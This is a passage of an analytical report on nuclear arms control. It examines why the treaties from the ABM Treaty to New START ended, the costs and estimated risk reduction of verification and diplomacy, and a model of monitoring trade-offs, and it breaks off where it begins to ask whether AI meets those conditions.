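| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 years | The US withdrew | The US wanted defences against missiles from smaller hostile states |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 years | The US withdrew | Russia's 9M729 missile |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 years | It reached its end date | Both governments were negotiating a replacement |
| Open Skies | 2002–2020 for the US, to 2021 for Russia | 19 years | The US withdrew, then Russia; other members remain | The US cited Russian limits on flights; Russia cited the American exit |
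| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 years | It reached its end date after one extension | The US called its limits outdated and wanted a deal that included China |

The three American withdrawals were lawful, because each treaty let a member leave after giving six months' notice.

### Violations

Evidence of a violation has rarely been enough to end a treaty. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk plainly broke the ABM Treaty, but the treaty lasted 19 years after the United States raised the issue. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014. President Obama tried to bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States stayed in the treaty until President Trump withdrew in 2019. Kristensen and colleagues report that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia has used the missile in dispute, the 9M729, in the war. The missile was clearly more than an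 experiment, though the debris does not settle how far Russia had tested it before 2019.

Another reason Trump left the INF Treaty was that it did not bind China. In 2017, the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. The United States also had satellites that could do much of the same work as the Open Skies flights. Violations seem to matter most when a government already doubts that a treaty is worth keeping.

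### Missile defence

President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty because he wanted to protect the whole country against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors, more than the 44 long-range interceptors the United States now has in silos, but it banned a nationwide defence of any size.

Russia responded mildly at first, saying the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect. But in 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as answers to American missile defence. New START covered neither weapon. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who accused China of a nuclear test, later cited Russian weapons outside the treaty as a reason not to extend it, in remarks quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). The end of the ABM Treaty therefore helped weaken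 the case for New START two decades later.

### China's build-up

New START gave the United States and Russia equal limits, which made sense while neither had another nuclear rival of similar size. China now has about 620 warheads. By January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. American planners worry about deterring both countries at once. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), wants a modest increase in the number of warheads on existing missiles because there are more targets in China. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, replies that Russia and China would probably add warheads too, which would leave the United States with the same problem.

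The Council on Foreign Relations also says that Chinese nuclear forces could match American ones by 2035. That seems unlikely for the whole stockpile. China would have to add about 340 warheads a year to reach the current American stockpile of 3,700, and SIPRI's estimate for China rose by only 20 in 2025. To match the 1,770 deployed American warheads, China would have to add about 130 a year and deploy its entire stockpile. It currently deploys about 34 warheads.

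China's growing arsenal was a weak reason to refuse one more year of limits in 2026, though it is a good reason to want a different treaty for the 2030s. The United States could have kept its stored warheads ready and loaded them later. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told the Senate that keeping the limits for a while would help the United States deal with China, because otherwise it might face a rapid Russian expansion at the same time. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* quotes her testimony.

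China refuses to negotiate limits because its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Insisting that China take part can therefore prevent a deal between the United States and Russia as well.

### Ratification

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve it, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. This makes agreements much easier to end than to replace. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after President Obama promised more than $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex. The Senate has not approved a nuclear arms control treaty since.

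Russian politics has caused similar problems. In 2000, the Russian parliament approved START II only on condition that the United States approve agreements meant to preserve the ABM Treaty, which the Senate never did. Domestic politics therefore explains the lack of replacements better than it explains the withdrawals.

### How New START ended

The two governments stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Late that year President Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a warhead freeze, which Russia rejected. Biden agreed to the full five-year extension two weeks after taking office, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the treaty did not allow another.

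After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off talks on strategic stability. That August, Russia refused to resume inspections under New START. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and Russia stopped sending the data and notifications it required. He said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that future talks would have to involve Britain and France. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits.

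Washington and Moscow had often kept arms control separate from their other disputes. President Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, rejected this separation in 2023. China took a similar position in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

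In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. Officials from both countries negotiated through the final night. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

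On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, then rejected Putin's offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". A week later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

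### What each side can no longer see

New START's expiry in February 2026 had a limited effect on what the United States and Russia could see of each other's nuclear forces, because inspections had stopped six years earlier and data exchanges three years earlier. But the two countries lost the commission that handled disputes and the treaty's promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. If a warning satellite now stops working, analysts may have more reason to suspect an attack.

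Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, expects intelligence estimates to become less precise, which would lead commanders to ask for more weapons. Suppose American analysts once estimated that Russia had between 1,500 and 1,550 warheads on missiles, but now estimate between 1,400 and 1,900. A cautious commander would plan for 1,900, even if Russia had not added any.

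### How fast could each side add warheads?

The next table uses estimates by the Federation of American Scientists, except that the figure for Russian bombers also draws on SIPRI.

| Forces | Possible American increase | Time | Possible Russian increase | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Hundreds; up to 800 weapons are available, some already at bomber bases | Days or weeks | About 390 | Hours or days for weapons at the bases |
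| Submarines | 400 to 500 | Many months | 200 to 300 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Probably years | About 400 | Several years |

American submarines would have to return to port in turn to load more warheads. Their missiles carry an average of four or five warheads each and could carry eight, but fully loading every missile would leave commanders unable to fire just a few warheads at a time. About half of the 400 American land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one.

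The fastest increase would come from bombers, but keeping nuclear weapons on American bombers would make the weapons more vulnerable to accidents and terrorists.

### Have forces grown since February?

Public estimates do not show an increase in deployed American or Russian warheads since New START expired, but they date from only a few weeks afterwards. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated 1,770 deployed American warheads in February, the same as SIPRI's January figure. Their March estimate for Russia, 1,796, also matched SIPRI's January figure.

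Russia's deployed force had grown before New START expired. SIPRI's estimates, which the Ukrainian news site Glavcom lists, rose from 1,588 warheads in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026. The latest figure includes about 1,596 on missiles, slightly more than the treaty's limit of 1,550. Outside estimates are not precise enough for such a small excess to prove a violation, and Kristensen and colleagues think Russia has stayed within the limits.

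The United States has taken steps that would make it easier to deploy more nuclear weapons. Congress provided $62 million to reopen four missile tubes on each submarine, and work was allowed to start in March 2026. Days after New START expired, the government said it was considering a larger arsenal, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). On 3 March the air force tested a Minuteman III with two warheads, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026). The test is weak evidence of a change in deployment, because the air force had tested the same type of missile with three warheads in 2020, while the treaty was in force.

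### Which gains are hardest to reverse?

| Gain | What it takes to reverse it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed missiles and submarines | Building new ones | Years |
| 500 tonnes of diluted Russian uranium | Enriching it again | Probably years, though Russia still has other weapons uranium |
| Limits on deployed warheads | Loading warheads from storage | From hours for some bombers to years for land-based missiles |
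| Inspections | An order to refuse them | At once |
| Data exchange | An order to stop sending data | At once |

Even destroying missiles gives only partial protection once a treaty ends, because a country can replace them with other designs. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a cruise missile designed for ships by launching it from the ground. Russia has since deployed a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, including in Belarus.

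Inspections are easy to stop and hard to restart. They depend on people who know the procedures and the other side's forces, and Elliott warns that experienced inspectors and negotiators are no longer training their successors. New START took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force, even though START I inspections had ended recently. Notifications of missile launches have lasted longer, partly because a separate agreement covers them.

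### The Shenzhen declaration

Six months after New START expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia and the United States were not discussing a replacement. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the situation "extremely dangerous" and urged new talks, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. In the last point, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no date for the dialogue and does not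 mention limits on weapons, verification, nuclear testing or a successor to New START.

Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov told the Russian news agency Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, with the United States alone or with China as well. He called the declaration a possible starting point, but said nuclear risks could not be separated from the other things that affect strategic stability.

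In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball calls the promise useful but far from sufficient. The same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 that included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have also held a formal dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no concrete results on arms control.

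China may have become slightly more flexible. Arms Control Today notes that Xi's statement at the summit left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. However, Trump said China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons (more than half of the American stockpile) in return for a halt to China's build-up.

One proposal would require less of all three. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out that China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, even if it fills every launcher it has. ECFR suggests that China might therefore accept that limit voluntarily, but warns that the arrangement could become unstable without verification. Like SALT I, it would not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

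### Is a treaty that expires a failure?

Critics argue that New START had failed well before it expired. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, cites the argument that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so it would have bound only the United States. This is a fair criticism of the last three years, but over its 15-year life the treaty provided inspections for about nine years and regular data exchanges for about 12. Even in 2024, almost two years after the suspension, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits.

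A treaty can be worthwhile even if its benefits end when it does. If a treaty lowered the yearly probability of nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.9 percent for 30 years, the chance of a war in that period would fall from about 26 to 24 percent, and nothing that happened later could undo that. Nobody knows whether any of these treaties had such an effect, but their expiry is not evidence against it.

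The INF Treaty was arguably the most worthwhile, because it kept a class of American missiles out of Europe for three decades. Russia's 9M729 missile undermined the ban only in its later years. New START's benefits were smaller and more fragile, since both countries can redeploy their stored warheads. But without the treaty, they would probably have kept those warheads anyway and might have deployed more of them sooner.

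## How much risk reduction did the money and diplomacy buy?

Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have cost very little compared with the weapons themselves. It is harder to say whether the money was well spent, because that depends on how much each effort lowered the risk of war. Budgets show what governments paid, and a 2024 survey shows what nuclear experts and skilled forecasters thought further measures could achieve.

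### What the efforts cost

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026. This is about 39 percent of the operating budget, and less than €1 million for each of the roughly 190 countries under safeguards. The true cost is somewhat higher, since the agency also relies on voluntary contributions. In 2024, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

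The test-ban organisation in Vienna has a budget of $139.31 million for 2026, according to the CTBTO's *The Organization*. Adding spending on safeguards brings the total to roughly $340 million a year.

The Nunn–Lugar programme was larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* reports that Congress appropriated more than $13 billion for Nunn–Lugar and related work in the former Soviet Union between 1992 and 2012. Besides deactivating 7,616 warheads, the money paid for destroying chemical weapons, securing nuclear material, tightening border controls and finding civilian work for weapons scientists. The average of about $1.7 million per warhead is therefore misleading, because it counts all of this spending.

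The cost of treaty inspections is harder to estimate because it is spread over several military and diplomatic budgets, but it was probably small. New START allowed the two countries a combined 36 inspections a year. Even at $5 million each, which is likely too high, they would cost $180 million a year, less than one day of planned American spending on nuclear forces.

Private foundations spent perhaps $30 million to $50 million a year on nuclear policy in the early 2020s. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest of them, has since stopped funding this work.

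| Item | Cost | Period |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear verification | €171.4 million (roughly $200 million) | 2026 |
| Test-ban organisation | $139.31 million | 2026 |
| Private funding of nuclear policy work | Perhaps $30–50 million | Per year, early 2020s |
| Nunn–Lugar and related programmes | Over $13 billion | Total, 1992–2012 |
| American nuclear forces | About $95 billion | Yearly average, 2025–2034 |
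| Nuclear weapons of all nine nuclear-armed states | $118.8 billion | 2025 |

The last figure is an estimate by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), reported in ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). That spending was a record, up 19 percent on 2024, according to CP24's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new arms race* (2026). At that rate, the nine governments spend about as much on nuclear weapons in a day as the world spends on safeguards and test monitoring in a year.

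ICAN puts the American share at $69.2 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) gives a higher average of about $95 billion a year, partly because it covers a decade of modernisation. Its ten-year total of $946 billion also includes $129 billion for possible cost overruns. The overrun allowance alone is about ten times the Nunn–Lugar figure, before adjusting for inflation. The office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* (2019) projected just under $50 billion a year.

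This comparison shows that governments could easily afford to spend more on restraint, but not that they should. Supporters of large nuclear forces think deterrence has prevented a war, so they would count much of the $95 billion as spending on risk reduction too.

### Years at the negotiating table

Diplomacy costs little money. A delegation of 50 people might cost $10 million to $20 million a year. The attention of leaders and officials is scarcer. The table shows how long some of the main negotiations took.

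| Negotiation | Approximate length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1962–63 | 6 months | Still in place |
| Incidents at Sea, 1971–72 | 7 months, with two short sessions | In force |
| Partial Test Ban, 1958–63 | 5 years | In force |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1969–72 | 2.5 years | Took effect |
| SALT II, 1972–79 | 6.5 years | Never entered into force |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1977–80 | 3 years | No agreement |
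| INF Treaty, 1981–87 | 6 years | Took effect |
| START I, 1982–91 | 9 years | Took effect |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1994–96 | 2.5 years | Not in force |
| New START, 2009–10 | 1 year | Took effect |

Counting calendar years overstates the time spent negotiating, because delegations met in rounds and the INF and START talks stopped for more than a year from late 1983. Still, about a third of the negotiating time in the table went to talks that produced no agreement or one that never took effect.

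The years spent on failed talks are part of the effort that arms control requires, because governments cannot tell in advance which talks will fail. If one negotiation in three succeeds and each takes three years, governments spend nine years negotiating, on average, for each success. Counting only the successful talks would put the figure at three years.

Arms control talks can be useful even when they fail to bring a treaty into force. The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II's limits for several years without ratifying it. Other efforts have produced much less. Governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on making fissile material for weapons, but more than 30 years later they still have no treaty.

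Ratifying a treaty can cost far more than negotiating it. While seeking the Senate's approval of New START, President Obama promised more than $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex, many times any plausible cost of inspections. The treaty doesn't account for all of that spending, since the United States would have modernised its ageing weapons and factories anyway. But if the promise brought forward or added even a tenth of it, that was still the treaty's largest cost.

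### What experts expected from new measures

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked how likely a nuclear catastrophe is and how much particular policies would lower the risk. The experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires.

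The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters and 10 percent in a separate sample of 401 members of the public. Spread over about 21 years, the experts' median is roughly 0.24 percent a year and the superforecasters' is roughly 0.05 percent.

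Estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent among the experts and from 0.15 to 2.3 percent among the superforecasters. People with higher estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those with lower estimates stressed the long record of deterrence and doubted that a war would hit enough large cities to kill 10 million people.

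Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five regional rivalries. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would more than double the risk of catastrophe.

Participants then considered six policies. Williams and colleagues told them to count only each policy's effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the governments. The researchers also asked participants how likely each policy was to be adopted, with and without $500 million for a nonprofit working to bring it about. The table gives the median answers.

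| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption, without → with $500 million: experts | Chance of adoption, without → with $500 million: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% → 25% | 10% → 18% |
| Reviews by every nuclear-armed state of how its weapons could be used by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% → 30% | 7% → 10% |
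| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% → 30% | 9% → 12% |
| Ratification of the CTBT by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% → 10% | 5% → 7% |
| End of the American president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% → 20% | 4% → 5% |
| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% → 6.5% | 5% → 9% |
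| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not asked | Not asked |

The survey's most striking result, in the last row, assumes that all six policies are adopted, which few participants expected. No single policy had more than a 20 percent chance of adoption without extra funding, and Williams and colleagues call the adoption of all six very unlikely.

Both groups liked the communications network best. It would connect leaders directly, in pairs or all together, over encrypted links built to survive attack. Supporters often cited the Cuban missile crisis. Sceptics replied that some governments don't use the hotlines they already have, and that a leader could use the network to mislead an opponent.

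Experts also rated limits on weapons fairly well. The median estimate from 25 experts was that a successor to New START would cut the risk by 20 percent. They gave it a 20 percent chance of adoption, rising to 25 percent with funding. The sample is small, and probably few of them would give odds that high now that the treaty has expired.

### What $500 million might buy

The survey's figures for the network can be combined in a simple formula:

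**risk removed = chance of catastrophe × share prevented by the policy × rise in the chance of adoption**

**experts: 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.125 percentage points**

**superforecasters: 0.01 × 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012 percentage points**

The experts' figures imply that spending $500 million would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 5 percent to just under 4.9 percent. The superforecasters' figures imply a reduction about a tenth as large.

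Multiplying medians gives a rough estimate, because the person with the middle answer to one question may have an extreme answer to another. Williams and colleagues also report the median cut in risk calculated from each person's own answers, which is 0.85 percentage points for experts and 0.1 for superforecasters, compared with 1.25 and 0.15 from multiplying the medians. The estimated effect of funding is also smaller. The median expert thought funding would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, raising it from 15 to 21 percent rather than 25. The superforecasters' multiplier of 1.3 raises it from 10 to 13 percent.

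With these figures, the same $500 million reduces risk by about 0.05 percentage points on the experts' estimate and 0.003 on the superforecasters'. Both estimates have fallen by more than half, although neither group changed its views.

Experts disagreed with each other much more than the typical expert disagreed with the typical superforecaster. The middle half of experts thought the network would remove anywhere from 0.02 to 4.4 percentage points of risk if governments adopted it, a range of more than 200 to one.

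Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because they asked about only one size of disaster and much of the value of prevention probably lies in avoiding wars that would kill far more than 10 million people. Leaving out those wars would make the policies look less valuable than they are. The spread of opinion is a more basic problem, which would remain even if the survey had covered larger wars.

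It is also unclear which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next few months, and their skill may not carry over to forecasts 20 years ahead. Experts know the subject better, but those with more years in the field were more sceptical that policies would help. Most of the experts came from universities and think tanks, few were from Russia or East Asia, and the list of policies leaned towards restraint. At a later webinar, Williams said this kind of work needs better ways to draw out and combine forecasts, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025).

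$500 million equals at least ten years of private spending on nuclear policy at the early-2020s rate. The survey did not ask whether $50 million would do nearly as well.

### Ranking the historical efforts

The next table lists the main historical efforts roughly from best to worst return. The fourth column shows confidence in the observable result, not confidence that the effort lowered the risk of war.

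| Effort | Cost | Most observable result | Confidence that the effort caused it | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 initiatives | Almost no negotiation, then years of dismantling | At least 17,000 tactical weapons withdrawn | Fairly high | Most cuts lasted, without verification |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Two short sessions and a yearly meeting | Fewer dangerous encounters | Medium | In force since 1972, with some breaches |
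| Hotline | Six months of talks and a communications link | Faster messages in 1967 and 1973 | High | In place since 1963 |
| Partial Test Ban | Five years of talks | Less radioactive fallout | Fairly high | In force since 1963 |
| INF Treaty | Six years of talks and 13 of inspections | 2,692 missiles destroyed | High | 31 years |
| NPT and safeguards | Roughly $200 million a year for safeguards | Only four new nuclear-armed states since 1968 | Medium | In force, but inspectors have lost access to key Iranian sites |
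| Nunn–Lugar | Over $13 billion in 20 years | 7,616 warheads deactivated | Medium, as Russia would have scrapped some anyway | High for destroyed missiles and submarines |
| Agreed Framework | Roughly $2.5 billion, mostly South Korean | Plutonium production frozen in North Korea | High | 8 years |
| CTBT | 2.5 years of talks and $139 million a year | No confirmed test outside North Korea since 1998 | Medium | Has lasted without the treaty entering into force |
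| START I and New START | Ten years of talks, inspections and political promises | Detailed knowledge of the other side's forces | High | Mostly lost by 2023 |

The ranking depends on what a reader values. Someone who cares only about the probability of war would rank the INF Treaty higher, because it gave leaders more time to decide, and the Partial Test Ban lower, because its clearest benefit was to public health. Someone who worries most about nuclear terrorism would put Nunn–Lugar near the top.

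When Congress debated the Nunn–Lugar programme in 1991, opponents also argued that American aid would free Soviet money for new weapons. This would have mattered more if Moscow had been ready to pay for the dismantling itself, but in the 1990s it had little money for dismantling or new weapons. The objection would be stronger against similar aid to Russia today.

The START treaties rank last mainly because their costs were high and their most certain benefit, information, disappeared when Russia stopped cooperating. This ranking may be too low. If the treaties prevented a new build-up in the 1990s or 2010s, they were worth far more than they cost, but the evidence that they did is weak.

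### Why the next dollar may buy less, or more

The average return on past spending is a poor guide to the value of spending more. Suppose a programme spends $100 million on guarding ten weapons depots, at $10 million each, starting with the worst guarded and ending with the best. The first depot accounts for half of the risk of theft, and the last for 1 percent. Each $10 million removes 10 percent of the risk on average, but the last $10 million removes only 1 percent, and after that, there are no more depots to guard.

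Nunn–Lugar followed a similar course. It began with missiles and submarines that a bankrupt government was willing to destroy. The programme's work in Russia wound down after the governing agreement expired in June 2013. By the 2016 budget request, nearly 60 percent of the Pentagon's funding for the programme was for reducing biological threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The programme's record in the 1990s is therefore a poor guide to what another billion dollars would achieve now.

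Sometimes money is not the constraint. Congress authorised $400 million for Nunn–Lugar in 1991, but American officials could not spend it in a former Soviet state until they had negotiated a legal agreement with that state's government. Mistrust and secrecy slowed those talks in 1992 and 1993. Money is not the constraint on safeguards in Iran today either. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all inspections there in February, and a larger budget would not get its inspectors into the bombed enrichment plants.

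An extra euro for the IAEA may now reduce risk more than the average euro spent. Its members froze the agency's budget for 2026 and 2027 without allowing for inflation, which cut €51 million from the original proposal. Countries still owed €124.2 million in contributions, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, according to an EU statement. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing, and the EU expects inspections to need more money.

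The test-ban organisation's members adopted a similar freeze in late 2025 (CTBTO, 2026). The EU has expressed concern about how this will affect upkeep of the monitoring stations. Governments have already paid to build most of the network, and maintaining a station costs much less than replacing it. A few million dollars for repairs could therefore preserve more ability to detect tests than the same money bought when the network was new.

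## Which conditions made nuclear agreements possible, and does AI meet them?

Arms races are expensive and often leave neither rival safer. Rivals could save the money by agreeing not to arm, but such agreements are rare, apparently because each side fears the other will cheat. A government could ease that fear by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments seldom allow this.

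### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms inspectors may see too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns things that would help an enemy attack it. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a model in which one state could arm in secret and another watches it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first requirement is roughly:

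**chance of discovery × value of the deal ≥ (chance that arming succeeds × value of the new weapons) − cost of arming**

The deal's value is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. Suppose it is worth 30 points, and a secret programme takes 4 points to run and has a 20 percent chance of producing weapons worth 100. Cheating gains 16 points on average, so the chance of discovery must be at least 16 ÷ 30, or 53 percent, to deter it. The other side will notice the new weapons if a programme succeeds, so monitoring has to catch about 42 percent of the programmes that have not yet succeeded.

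If satellites alone can catch 50 percent of violations, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If satellites catch only 20 percent, the deal depends on how much inspection the watched state can safely allow. A deal is possible if that state can accept inspections that catch 60 percent, but not if inspections that catch more than 30 percent would expose it to attack.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, even if one side could arm very quickly. The other side would discover cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Fast-moving technology alone therefore does not rule out an agreement.

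### Palaces, battleships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

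The recordings are good evidence that Saddam's fear for his own safety shaped how he treated inspectors. But Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that without this trade-off there would have been no war in 2003, because a government already trying to remove him might have rejected any inspection result.

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited battleships in treaties of 1922 and 1930 without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, and spies could easily see one in a shipyard. The same governments never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so inspectors would have had to visit them. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material were so low that France would have learned how little Britain could do to defend it.

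In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, but eight years later they signed SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but Soviet missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet missile force and space programme shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets took off from a few well-known centres. Better satellites and this separation both made missiles easier to count, and we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

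The INF talks come closer to an experiment, because the weapons and the two countries stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. In the first round, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round, it proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others. The Soviet Union agreed to inspections, but Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so the new plan was not the only difference.

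Other scholars put more weight on politics. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. This fits with Coe and Vaynman's theory, since a shared interest can explain why two governments want a deal, and monitoring can explain which weapons it covers. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union gave up modern missiles.

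### When civilian and military uses look alike

The trade-off is worse for technologies whose military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart, because inspectors have to look more closely. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a civilian enrichment plant looks much like a military one.

Close inspections also give away more when armed forces and businesses use the technology widely. An inspector at a nuclear reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory might learn about many military and commercial products that the agreement does not cover.

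| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships, tanks and combat aircraft: some limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: the NPT, with intrusive safeguards | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites and biotechnology: almost no limits that anyone can verify |

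Nuclear material needs close inspection, but the risks are usually low enough for governments to allow it. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage in nuclear plants. They did not mention wider risks to their defences, and they saw inspection as a useful way to show Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978, ran into both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American space shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites. The two governments never reached an agreement.

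Sorting technologies like this takes judgment, and knowing which treaties succeeded may bias the sorting. Chemical weapons are also an awkward case, because private companies make and use chemicals throughout the economy, yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention includes inspections of industry. Those inspections gave away few military secrets because armed forces used chemical weapons for only a few purposes, and negotiators added limits to protect companies' trade secrets. Private ownership and wide civilian use therefore make an agreement harder but do not rule it out.

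### Why Moscow refused the Baruch Plan

The United States made its most ambitious offer of nuclear arms control when it was the only country with the bomb. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advice from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished a plan for international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, changed the plan significantly and presented it that June. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself.

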